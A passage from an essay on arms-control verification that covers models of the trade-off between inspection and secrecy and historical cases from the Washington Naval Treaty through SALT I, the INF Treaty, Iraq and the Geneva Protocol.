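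In the model, an open deal has to satisfy two conditions. The first has the same form as the condition for a closed deal. It uses the higher detection chance that inspectors provide, and it recalculates S and V to allow for a watcher that starts a conflict while it still has inspectors in the country. The second condition is new:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is what the watcher could expect from a conflict in which it exploited what its inspectors had learned. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states have already divided by the time either can break the deal. The rest of the left-hand side is what the builder could expect if it expelled the inspectors and then armed openly. The right-hand side is the total value of the disputed issues, which is 20 in the illustration. A deal has to give each state at least as much as it could get by breaking it, so if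 those two amounts add up to more than the total, no division will satisfy both states.

In the illustration, the watcher's prospects in a conflict are worth 12 without inspectors. Inspections can raise them to about 13.4 before the second condition fails if λ is 0.10, but only to about 12.6 if λ is 0.20. A short breakout time therefore makes a deal harder to sustain for two reasons, since the watcher needs to see more and the builder can safely reveal less.

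The two conditions set a minimum and a maximum level of inspection. Below the minimum, the builder would cheat, and above the maximum, the watcher would exploit what it had learned. If inspectors can examine what they need to without being close to many secrets, a range of inspection levels is acceptable to both states. If a little more access exposes a great deal, the minimum can exceed the maximum. In that case no level is acceptable to both, and the states keep arming even though an agreement would leave both better off.

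Coe and Vaynman also prove that without the trade-off some deal is always possible, however much the builder would gain from cheating. Suppose inspectors could see everything relevant to the agreement and nothing else. If the builder broke the deal, the watcher would know at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. The deal would leave the watcher's military position no worse, and both sides would save money in the meantime.

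This result depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short, so that only a modest amount of arming can happen before the watcher reacts. In the illustration with λ at 0.30, which breaks that assumption, even perfect detection was not enough. If a state could gain a decisive advantage faster than its rival's government could read a report and act on it, inspections would not make the agreement hold.

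The trade-off is more severe for some weapons and countries than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, which inspectors can visit without seeing much else. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, and a state can pass it off as testing ordinary explosives, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. Inspections also threaten a state less if civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on its armed forces and economy.

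States can ease the problem by giving inspections to a third party that reports only whether each side is complying, as long as both sides believe that it is impartial and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated it. Better satellites can also make inspectors unnecessary. A more drastic option is to ban the civilian version of a technology along with the military one. Between the world wars, governments could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have removed the need to tell an army truck from a farmer's. Coe and Vaynman use this example to show how much such a ban would sacrifice, since countries would have had to give up motor transport.

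### What the model leaves out

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state monitoring a deal can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because a state that expects to be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply. This matters most where military and civilian work look alike, because the ambiguity that hides a real breach can also make a compliant factory look like a violation.

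In the model, states always punish violations they detect. This assumption has some basis, since the punishment is only what each state would do anyway without a deal. But real governments often don't punish violations they detect. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, yet the United States stayed in the treaty and negotiated new ones. The two governments did not settle the matter until 1989.

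Such restraint can preserve a useful agreement, but it also weakens deterrence. Suppose the watcher in the illustration acts on only half of the attempts it detects. With λ at 0.10, the detection chance it needs rises from 0.22 to 0.43. With λ at 0.20, the required detection chance would exceed 1, so no amount of monitoring could sustain the deal.

The model has only two states, so neither has to worry, as the delegates of 1899 did, about a third that never signed. It also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Coe and Vaynman recognise that domestic opponents often block agreements, but they attribute much of this to the trade-off, which prevents negotiators from getting the monitoring that would satisfy the sceptics.

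Egel and Vaynman put more weight on politics. They note that Soviet leaders had resisted inspections partly because they feared openness would make their own citizens doubt the system, and that in the mid-1980s the leadership changed its mind about how much secrecy it needed. Domestic pressure can also push a government to demand more access than it needs to check compliance, which may prevent a deal. The least access one side will accept and the most the other will allow therefore depend partly on opinion, and can change even if the weapons don't.

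Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq's weapons programmes, the great powers between the wars and the Cold War superpowers, and find that agreements appeared and failed roughly where it predicts. These arms races account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, which indicates how important the cases are but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

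### Political change as an opening

Coe and Vaynman assume that each state knows the other's costs and gains, so the watcher is unsure only about whether the builder is currently arming. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman considers uncertainty about how strong the other side's incentive to cheat is. She defines this uncertainty as greatest when a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival has a strong incentive to cheat. A government that puts the chance at 10 or 90 percent is fairly sure.

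Political upheaval in the rival state can move a government towards that middle point. A new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or mass protests give the government reason to think its assessment of the rival may be out of date, even if it can't tell whether the change is for the better. Vaynman argues that such upheaval makes agreements more likely in two ways.

States that had expected each other to behave well may have relied on an informal understanding. Once they become less sure, they hedge by writing it down and adding light monitoring, such as notifications or reports. Vaynman's example is the Lahore Declaration, which India and Pakistan signed in 1999 after a modest thaw in relations. States that had expected cheating may instead gamble on a heavily monitored deal, as Washington and Moscow did with the INF Treaty. Vaynman also examines the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which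 came after food riots in Egypt and an election that changed the government in Israel.

Her account is compatible with the model but has a different emphasis. A deal is harder to sustain when a state doubts whether its rival is arming today, but doubt about the rival's motives can help if the state would otherwise be certain that the rival would cheat. The hedging route is also another reason not to infer too much from lightly monitored agreements that held, because the parties already expected each other to comply.

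For the doctoral dissertation on which the book is based, Vaynman assembled a data set of agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other influences, she found that both leadership change and public unrest made an agreement more likely. As her theory predicts, the link between such upheaval and the type of monitoring depended on the states' previous relations. The book's statistical analysis compares pairs of states, including pairs that reached no agreement.

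This supports the claim that political change creates openings, but most openings don't produce agreements, because leaders change often and agreements are rare. The correlation could also have other explanations. An economic crisis, for example, could cause protests and also make the government eager to spend less on weapons, which might lead to an agreement even if the rival's beliefs had not changed.

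### Military technology in civilian life

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so knowing that a technology is "dual-use" doesn't help much in judging whether states can limit it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) replace the label with two variables. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity, which is high for warships and low for microbes. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military version has its own development path, where and how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly a state could convert civilian equipment to military use.

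"Integration" is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses, such as drones, tend to be highly integrated. Inspectors who visited a commercial drone factory to check a limit on armed drones could also learn trade secrets and how many military drones the country could produce in a war. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

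In the model, poor distinguishability lowers the watcher's chance of detecting a breach without help, and high integration makes inspections more damaging. Vaynman and Volpe expect the worst results where both problems occur together, which they call a "dead zone". They classified 24 weapon technologies and counted 29 cases, because some technologies changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
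|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases: long-range missiles since 1970, spacecraft before 1970. States agreed limits with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships and machine guns. In eight, states agreed limits and relied on unilateral monitoring. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some limits came with intrusive inspections, and others covered only visible acts such as use in battle. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, spacecraft since 1970. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. |

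Spacecraft moved from the best category to the worst between the 1960s and the late 1970s. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provisions for verifying that ban. By the late 1970s spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock with one another, and a vehicle that could repair a satellite could also disable one.

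The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all of them failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. Armies and businesses had also come to depend on satellites, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much.

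The pattern across the 29 cases fits the theory, but the sample is small and Vaynman and Volpe assigned the scores themselves. In a few of the cases involving technologies with many uses, victors had imposed the limits on defeated states, which is weak evidence of what rivals will accept freely. The study also leaves out components such as microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of the technologies they excluded would have fallen in the dead zone, where the absence of limits would have seemed to support their theory. They excluded them partly because states had little interest in limiting them anyway. They also don't claim that technology alone determines the outcome.

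A government can also partly choose how easy it is to tell its military technology from its civilian technology. Soviet long-range missiles became easier to tell from space rockets once the Soviet Union put them in hardened underground silos, away from its space-launch sites. The Soviet Union wasn't trying to help American analysts, but a government that wanted a limit to hold could deliberately separate its military equipment from its civilian equipment.

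## How compliance was seen in past agreements

From 1922 the main naval powers limited battleships for more than a decade without inspectors. Only a few dockyards in the world could build a battleship, and the work took years, mostly in the open.

### Battleships

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by listing the ships he thought each navy, including America's, should scrap. After about ninety days of bargaining, five powers signed a treaty that capped the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of their aircraft carriers (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924).

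| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital-ship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

Anyone with a view of the harbour could follow most of what a navy did to comply with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions, nobody could start building one until November 1931. Japan alone gave up fourteen that were unfinished or only planned, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. A navy had six months to make a surplus ship useless for war by removing its guns, ammunition and radio, among many other things. It then had another year to sink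 the ship, break it up or turn it into a target.

The treaty required each navy to tell the others when it laid the keel of a replacement ship, and to give the ship's displacement, length, beam and draught. But foreign officers had no right to measure the ship themselves. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of the agreements between the world wars, found no sign that the negotiators of any of the naval treaties had considered a control body. The navies apparently planned to rely on their attachés, the officers posted to embassies abroad, who rarely complained of having too little information to judge compliance.

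Coe and Vaynman found in the British archives that in 1932 the Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships and the size of their guns. It conceded that spies might miss a small excess in tonnage but expected to notice a large one.

Tonnage is harder to judge because an observer can't weigh a battleship and has to calculate its weight from the volume of water the hull displaces. The underwater part of a hull 700 feet long, 100 feet wide and 30 feet deep would fit in a box of 2.1 million cubic feet. If it fills 58 percent of that box, the ship displaces about 34,800 tons, since 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh a ton. An error of three feet in the depth changes the result by about 3,500 tons. The treaty also measured ships without their fuel, so an observer had to guess how full the tanks were.

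Most of the cheating that did occur was in tonnage. Italy, Japan and Germany built ships over the agreed limits, but none of them managed to hide a whole battleship. The 1968 study's conclusion that the signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties is too generous. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers were well above the 10,000 tons allowed. The British learned this about one of them, the *Gorizia*, in 1936, when an explosion damaged it and the Italians had to bring it to Gibraltar for repairs. Germany accepted the 35,000-ton limit for battleships in a separate agreement with Britain in 1937. It declared the *Bismarck* at that weight but built it at more than 41,000 tons.

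American officers did worry about another part of the Washington treaty, the freeze on fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which Japan had obtained in return for accepting the lower ratio. The freeze covered the islands Japan governed there, but foreign naval observers could not visit them. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, American officers who had at first scorned inspection gradually came to want some.

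The powers met again in London in 1930. Their new treaty, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. It also limited total cruiser tonnage, which the Washington treaty had not done. The United States could have 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers, Britain 146,800 and Japan 108,400, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

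Japan's share was 60 percent of the American one, but its naval chief of staff, Admiral Kato Kanji, had demanded 70. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Prime Minister Hamaguchi overruled Kato with the emperor's help, but an assailant shot Hamaguchi soon afterwards and he eventually died. Kato's allies then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy. Japan now wanted parity. When Britain and the United States refused it at a later conference, the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936, and the tonnage limits expired at the end of that year.

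The naval treaty system ended through open withdrawal, and better monitoring would not have saved it. The U.S. Naval Institute says Britain and the United States did not try very hard to keep it going either. In the 1920s their leaders had thought that cutting military budgets would help the economy, but by 1936 many thought the opposite. With France they signed a weaker treaty that limited battleship guns to 14 inches. According to the treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the lower one by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit went back to 16.

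Attachés and spies could count battleships fairly well, but a determined government could mislead them about how powerful each one was. In November 1937, when naval treaties no longer bound it, Japan began building the *Yamato* behind screens of rope matting at the Kure dockyard. American intelligence learned that new battleships were coming but expected them to have 16-inch guns. The *Yamato* carried 18-inch guns and displaced more than 60,000 tons.

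### Armies and air forces between the wars

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, although about sixty states discussed such limits for more than two years at a conference in Geneva that opened in 1932. Coe and Vaynman blame this failure on the difficulty of observing what mattered. Peacetime numbers were still a poor guide to an army's strength, as Schwarzhoff had said in 1899. A country with conscription could call up trained men within days. British officials noted in 1921 that France could also draft skilled mechanics from civilian trades into its air force. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and some airliners could themselves carry bombs.

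The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft, and Allied officers toured Germany's barracks and factories to check compliance. The British and French governments both thought the inspections had worked, but the 1968 study found far more violations of the Versailles limits than of the naval treaties. From the mid-1920s, for instance, Germany trained pilots at a base in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go.

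According to the study, inspection had little to do with compliance, and states broke limits that were imposed on them but mostly kept those they had negotiated. That may be right, but the comparison is biased because inspectors find violations that would otherwise stay hidden. Compliance with the naval treaties looks better partly because nobody was measuring the cruisers.

Britain refused to admit inspectors. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that they might discover how small its stocks of war material had become, and said that this was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers worried particularly about France, which Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help defend against a German attack. They feared that France would stop relying on this promise if it saw "the nakedness of the land". The United States was similarly reluctant to let Japan find out how weakly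 defended the Philippines were.

Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for an alternative explanation, that governments limited weapons suited to attack and left defensive ones alone. Each delegation tended to classify the weapons it relied on as defensive.

Their explanation is incomplete, though, because France and Germany would still have disagreed about how strong each should be even if every state had opened its barracks to inspectors. France would not reduce its army without a firm promise of help against Germany, and Germany would not accept permanent inferiority. Hitler withdrew Germany from the Geneva conference in October 1933.

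### Missiles and silos

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of bombers, missile defences and long- and medium-range missiles, with extensive inspections to check compliance. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials also worried that inspectors at American plants might learn about the design of warheads and about the decoys and other devices that help warheads get past defences. The officials decided that such inspections were not in the country's interest, but that they could not judge Soviet compliance without them. Coe and Vaynman quote a senior American who said that inspection was "really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians".

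Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites, but the United States had been photographing Soviet missile sites from orbit since 1960, so satellites can't be the whole explanation. The negotiators also changed what they were limiting. The freeze would have covered missiles, which a country can build and store indoors. SALT I covered launchers, chiefly underground silos and the tubes on submarines. A silo takes many months to dig and never moves, so satellites have plenty of chances to photograph it.

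The balance of forces had also changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have made that lead permanent. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers than the United States. Coe and Vaynman mention the Soviet disadvantage in 1964 only in a footnote, but it probably did much to make the freeze unattractive to Moscow. Satellites explain better than the changed balance why Washington stopped asking for inspectors.

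SALT I also protected the satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" or use deliberate concealment to impede them. The vague phrase was convenient for the United States, which did not publicly admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978. The promises did not let either side see anything new, but they settled an old argument over whether satellite photography was espionage, as Soviet diplomats had claimed in the early 1960s. They also made hiding a launcher a violation in itself, so if a state covered its silos, the other side could complain about the covers without proving what was underneath.

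In the 1972 SALT I agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's verification satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. In 1973, the Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews had put over missile silos they were upgrading. The United States said the shelters kept the weather out, but in 1977 it cut their size by almost half. The agreements did not ban anti-satellite weapons, which the Soviet Union went on testing against its own targets. They also exempted existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue.

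### Underground tests

Satellites were little help in detecting underground nuclear tests. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, which is how the United States detected the first Soviet test in 1949. When a bomb explodes underground, most of the debris stays there, so the United States had to rely on seismographs, whose readings were ambiguous.

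In early 1963, Washington was requesting seven inspections a year, down from an earlier twenty. Its experts would have been able to visit the site of a suspicious tremor and look for drilling equipment or leaking radioactive gas. Khrushchev had offered three, and believed American go-betweens had told him that would be enough. The two sides also had not agreed on how an inspection would work, as War on the Rocks notes, so compromising on five would not have produced a treaty.

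A top-secret paper prepared that year for the American arms control agency took the Soviet fear of spying seriously. It judged that the Soviet government mainly feared revealing targets for a strike on its nuclear forces, but also objected to any authority on its soil that it did not control. The Soviet Union did not object to all inspections. Coe and Vaynman point out that it had accepted them in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, under which inspectors would visit polar research stations rather than Soviet bases.

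In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each government thought it could detect such tests without anyone's permission.

American officials kept arguing about the tests they had left out of the ban. A record of their discussions in late 1964, published by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), shows that Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, advised that until the United States had reviewed the subject, it should not hint publicly that it might accept fewer inspections. Both countries were interested in using nuclear explosives for civil engineering, but Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson did not see how the United States could get assurances about such explosions without revealing the technology of its own devices. The Joint Chiefs of Staff would support a complete ban only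 with adequate verification, and doubted that the government should rely on methods still under development.

### The factory gate

Counting silos from orbit stopped working once missiles became mobile. The Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads and could reach most of Europe, travelled on a large truck that could drive at night and park under cover. In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States therefore proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with nearly unrestricted access to any site that might be connected to missiles.

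The Soviet Union at first refused inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections during the Cold War that it would not have considered safe to accept itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began to agree. Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet negotiator, remarked that the Americans were asking to stand at the gates of missile factories while his side was offering to let them in, though some of this may have been bluff.

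American officials now had to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn in American plants about stealth aircraft, radar or manufacturing methods. Sceptics in Washington called the US plan for "anytime, anywhere" inspections the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recommended no on-site inspections at all. The United States eventually abandoned the proposal.

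The negotiators still had to deal with one Soviet factory that had produced the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and would go on producing the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages, and both left the factory in closed canisters. Inspectors would learn a great deal about the SS-25 if they opened every canister, but the factory could go on shipping SS-20s if they opened none.

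The second stages had different dimensions, however, so American engineers proposed an X-ray scanner at the factory gate that would measure the second stage through the canister wall and record little else. The Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratories in late 1983 how to monitor a factory's exits, and the laboratory built a full-scale demonstration site during the second round of talks. American experts then had to explain the equipment to their Soviet counterparts. Even after the treaty took effect, Soviet officials complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the two sides had agreed.

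The scanner was one part of the INF Treaty's inspections. Inspectors also checked each side's initial declarations, watched missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed and made visits at short notice. An American team stayed at the gate of the Soviet factory, and a Soviet team stayed at the gate of a plant in the United States.

American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some missiles. They accepted this partly because the treaty banned the whole class, and an army can't openly test or train with a weapon it isn't supposed to have. The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and when Russia later developed a banned missile, the United States had to detect it by its own means.

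The scanner does not explain why the Soviet leaders changed their minds. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Marshal Akhromeyev, argued against inspections of conventional forces in Europe because foreigners would discover how disorganised the Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The civilian leaders outvoted him. Foreign Minister Shevardnadze later wrote that the resistance to inspection had basically been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take him to mean weaknesses that would embarrass the generals, rather than ones an enemy could exploit in a war. On this reading, the military had exaggerated the danger of inspections for years, and the leaders discovered this only when they questioned it.

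### Iraq, 1991–2003

Inspections threatened the government of Iraq much more directly. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and kept sanctions in place until it did. The Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to inspect the country with the help of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

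Foreign intelligence services could not have judged Iraq's compliance without inspectors. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq concealed how advanced its nuclear programme was. After the war it hid most of its biological programme for four years, and much of the truth emerged only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 after a family quarrel.

By 1996 Iraq had no banned weapons and had suspended its programmes, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to the risk that inspections would reveal how Saddam was protected. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons laboratory but were also where he lived. They also needed to interview the staff and search the buildings of the Special Security Office, which had concealed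 the weapons programmes and was also responsible for Saddam's safety.

Saddam Hussein had good reason to worry about the inspections. The United States was supporting his domestic opponents, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to communicate with people planning a coup. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq blocked were to sites connected with Saddam's security.

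American analysts found little direct evidence that Iraq's weapons programmes had continued. This did not reassure them, because Iraq had been so good at hiding things before, and in 1997, 1999 and 2002 the intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Iraq had also made its innocence harder to prove, because in 1991 it had secretly destroyed many weapons without inspectors present and could not fully document the destruction.

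Coe and Vaynman argue that if complete inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted them and the United States would not have invaded. The first claim is easier to believe than the second. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and they entered presidential palaces and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway. By then, removing Saddam had been official US policy for more than four years, so it isn't clear what Iraq could have gained by proving that it had disarmed. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, later established that the weapons were gone, but it could search so freely only because the regime had already fallen.

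### Fitting the limit to the view

In the Cold War agreements, and to a lesser extent the naval ones, governments chose what to limit partly based on what they could check.

| Agreement | What the parties limited | How others could check | What they left unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | Tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Attachés, spies, newspapers, declared dimensions | Number of cruisers and submarines |
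| Test-ban treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Air samples and other remote sensors | Underground tests |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile silos and submarine launch tubes | Satellites | Missiles in storage, warheads per missile |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, inspections, an X-ray scanner | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft |

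This made the limits easier to keep, but it also made clear where each government could still compete. After 1922 the navies built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton ceiling. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

Governments considered what others could see, but they also tended to leave out weapons they wanted to keep, and difficulties with verification could serve as a respectable reason. In 1922 the naval powers set no limit on the number of cruisers because they could not agree on one, although a cruiser is almost as hard to hide as a battleship. Britain still wanted 70 cruisers in 1927. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) observes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to make significant changes to its planned nuclear forces.

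Both motives affected the most important omission from SALT I. In the late 1960s the United States learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. Satellite images can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. But engineers have to test such a system in flight, and radars and ships can track the warheads as they separate, so a ban on testing might have been enforceable without inspectors. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deployment but insisted on inspections, which the Soviet Union was sure to reject. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing, which would have let it catch up. Neither side pushed hard for a ban. By 1980 each side had more than twice as many warheads on its long-range missiles as in 1970, though neither had more silos than in 1972.

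## Agreements whose breach could not be seen

Silos and battleships are hard to hide, which helped governments limit them without inspectors. But states have also made promises that outsiders had almost no way to check. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40 percent of the 128 arms agreements it examined, dating from 1817 to 2021, provide for no oversight.

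Satellites and attachés could detect some weapons, but not germ weapons or nuclear artillery shells. A tank for growing anthrax can look like one for making vaccine, and a nuclear shell fits an ordinary gun. Poison gas is a mixed case, because the victims of an attack know about it, but nobody can be sure beforehand how much an enemy has.

### The Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using germs as well as gas, but not possessing them. It had no provisions for checking compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, says this was because the Protocol was a rule of warfare rather than an arms control agreement.

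France ratified the Protocol in 1926 with two reservations, and Britain, the Soviet Union and many other states made similar ones. France accepted the ban only towards other parties, and would stop observing it towards any enemy that used the forbidden weapons or whose allies did. According to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, such reservations turned the Protocol into an agreement not to use gas or germs first.

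The reservations also gave armies a legal reason to keep gas, since a state needed a stock to reply in kind. But they improved on the general participation clause in the 1899 gas declaration, because when a state outside the Protocol entered a war, the parties could use gas against that state but still not against each other. Most parties have since withdrawn their reservations, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), because the later treaties on germ and chemical weapons allow no exception for retaliation.

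### Ethiopia and China

Italy ratified the Protocol in 1928 without reservations, and Ethiopia joined in 1935. Italy invaded Ethiopia that October, and in December its aircraft began attacking with mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters the skin and lungs. The Ethiopians had no gas and few masks, and many of their soldiers fought barefoot. Foreign Red Cross doctors treated the burns, so the attacks did not stay secret for long. Italy sometimes denied them and sometimes defended them as reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities. Its defence ministry did not admit the gas attacks until 1996.

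Japan's army used gas in China hundreds of times between 1937 and 1945, at first mostly irritants and later mustard gas as well. Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so these attacks violated the older Hague rules against poison rather than the Protocol.

Japan also used germs. In October 1940 a Japanese aircraft dropped grain and plague-infected fleas on the city of Ningbo, and about a hundred people died in the outbreak that followed. China accused Japan, but the germ attack was harder to prove than a gas attack because plague also occurs naturally in parts of China. A Japanese court first acknowledged the germ attacks in 2002.

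Both countries were more careful with enemies that could retaliate in kind. Italy still had its gas when it went to war with Britain in 1940 but did not use it. Japan used gas against British and American troops in only a few isolated incidents. Neither country's weapons or legal obligations had changed much, so the Protocol alone can't explain the difference.

### Why armies in Europe did not use gas

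The main armies in Europe all had poison gas during the Second World War, and most expected the enemy to use it. Apart from a few isolated or disputed incidents, none of them used it in battle.

Fear of retaliation is the explanation with the most direct evidence. In May 1942 Winston Churchill announced that if Germany used gas against the Soviet army, Britain would use it on German cities. A month later Franklin Roosevelt gave Japan a similar warning about using gas in China, although the United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975. The Allies also kept gas near the front so they could retaliate quickly. In December 1943 German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. The gas killed at least 80 servicemen.

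German chemists had discovered nerve agents, which can kill within minutes, and German factories made about 12,000 tonnes of one called tabun. The Allies had no nerve agents. By postwar accounts, Hitler asked the chemist Otto Ambros about these agents in May 1943, and Ambros told him that the Allies could probably make them too, and in larger quantities. The threat that helped restrain Hitler was therefore partly imaginary, and inspectors in British and American factories might have weakened it by finding that the factories made no nerve agents.

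Another explanation is that gas had little military value. Its effect depends on the weather, masks protect well against many kinds, and an army that contaminates the ground then has to advance across it. These drawbacks made gas unattractive to Germany while it was advancing quickly between 1939 and 1941. The explanation is weaker for 1944, when Allied troops had to land on a few crowded beaches. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces, later wrote that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach could have made them lose their foothold. British generals had likewise planned in 1940 to spray mustard gas on any German troops who landed in England.

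Armies were also badly prepared for gas warfare. The German army relied on hundreds of thousands of horses, which were hard to protect from gas, and Germany did not have enough masks for its civilians. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributes much of this to military culture, arguing that officers trained for other kinds of war had little interest in gas and neglected it. But the other causes may partly explain the lack of preparation, since an army that does not expect to use a weapon has little reason to prepare for it.

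The evidence for a moral taboo, a sense that using gas is wrong whatever the advantage, varies by country. Roosevelt detested gas and publicly ruled out using it first. Churchill told his chiefs of staff in July 1944 that it was absurd to consider morality, and they talked him out of using gas mainly on practical grounds. The German government murdered more than two million people, most of them Jews, with gas in extermination camps and vans, so it is hard to believe that moral disgust kept Hitler from using gas in battle. A taboo could still have mattered indirectly, by making officers reluctant to work on gas before the war.

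Fear of retaliation best explains why Italy and Japan treated weak enemies differently from strong ones, though racism may also explain some of the difference. The political scientist Richard Price has pointed out that Europeans regarded the ban as a rule among "civilised" nations, much as Ardagh had defended the dum-dum in 1899 as a bullet for use against "savages". But American actions in 1945 also suggest that fear of retaliation mattered. After Germany surrendered, Japan was too weak to retaliate effectively, and Roosevelt, who had opposed gas, was dead. That May, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, raised the idea of using gas against the last Japanese strongholds, and his staff studied it. Japan surrendered before the government had to decide.

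### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons, whether or not anyone else did. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, trace the decision to a review that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered that May. The president's science advisers reported that germs acted slowly, stored poorly and had unpredictable effects, so they were of little use on a battlefield. The National Security Council judged that their value for retaliation was "not great", and the United States already had a large and more reliable nuclear arsenal. The council wanted to keep chemical weapons, partly as a deterrent.

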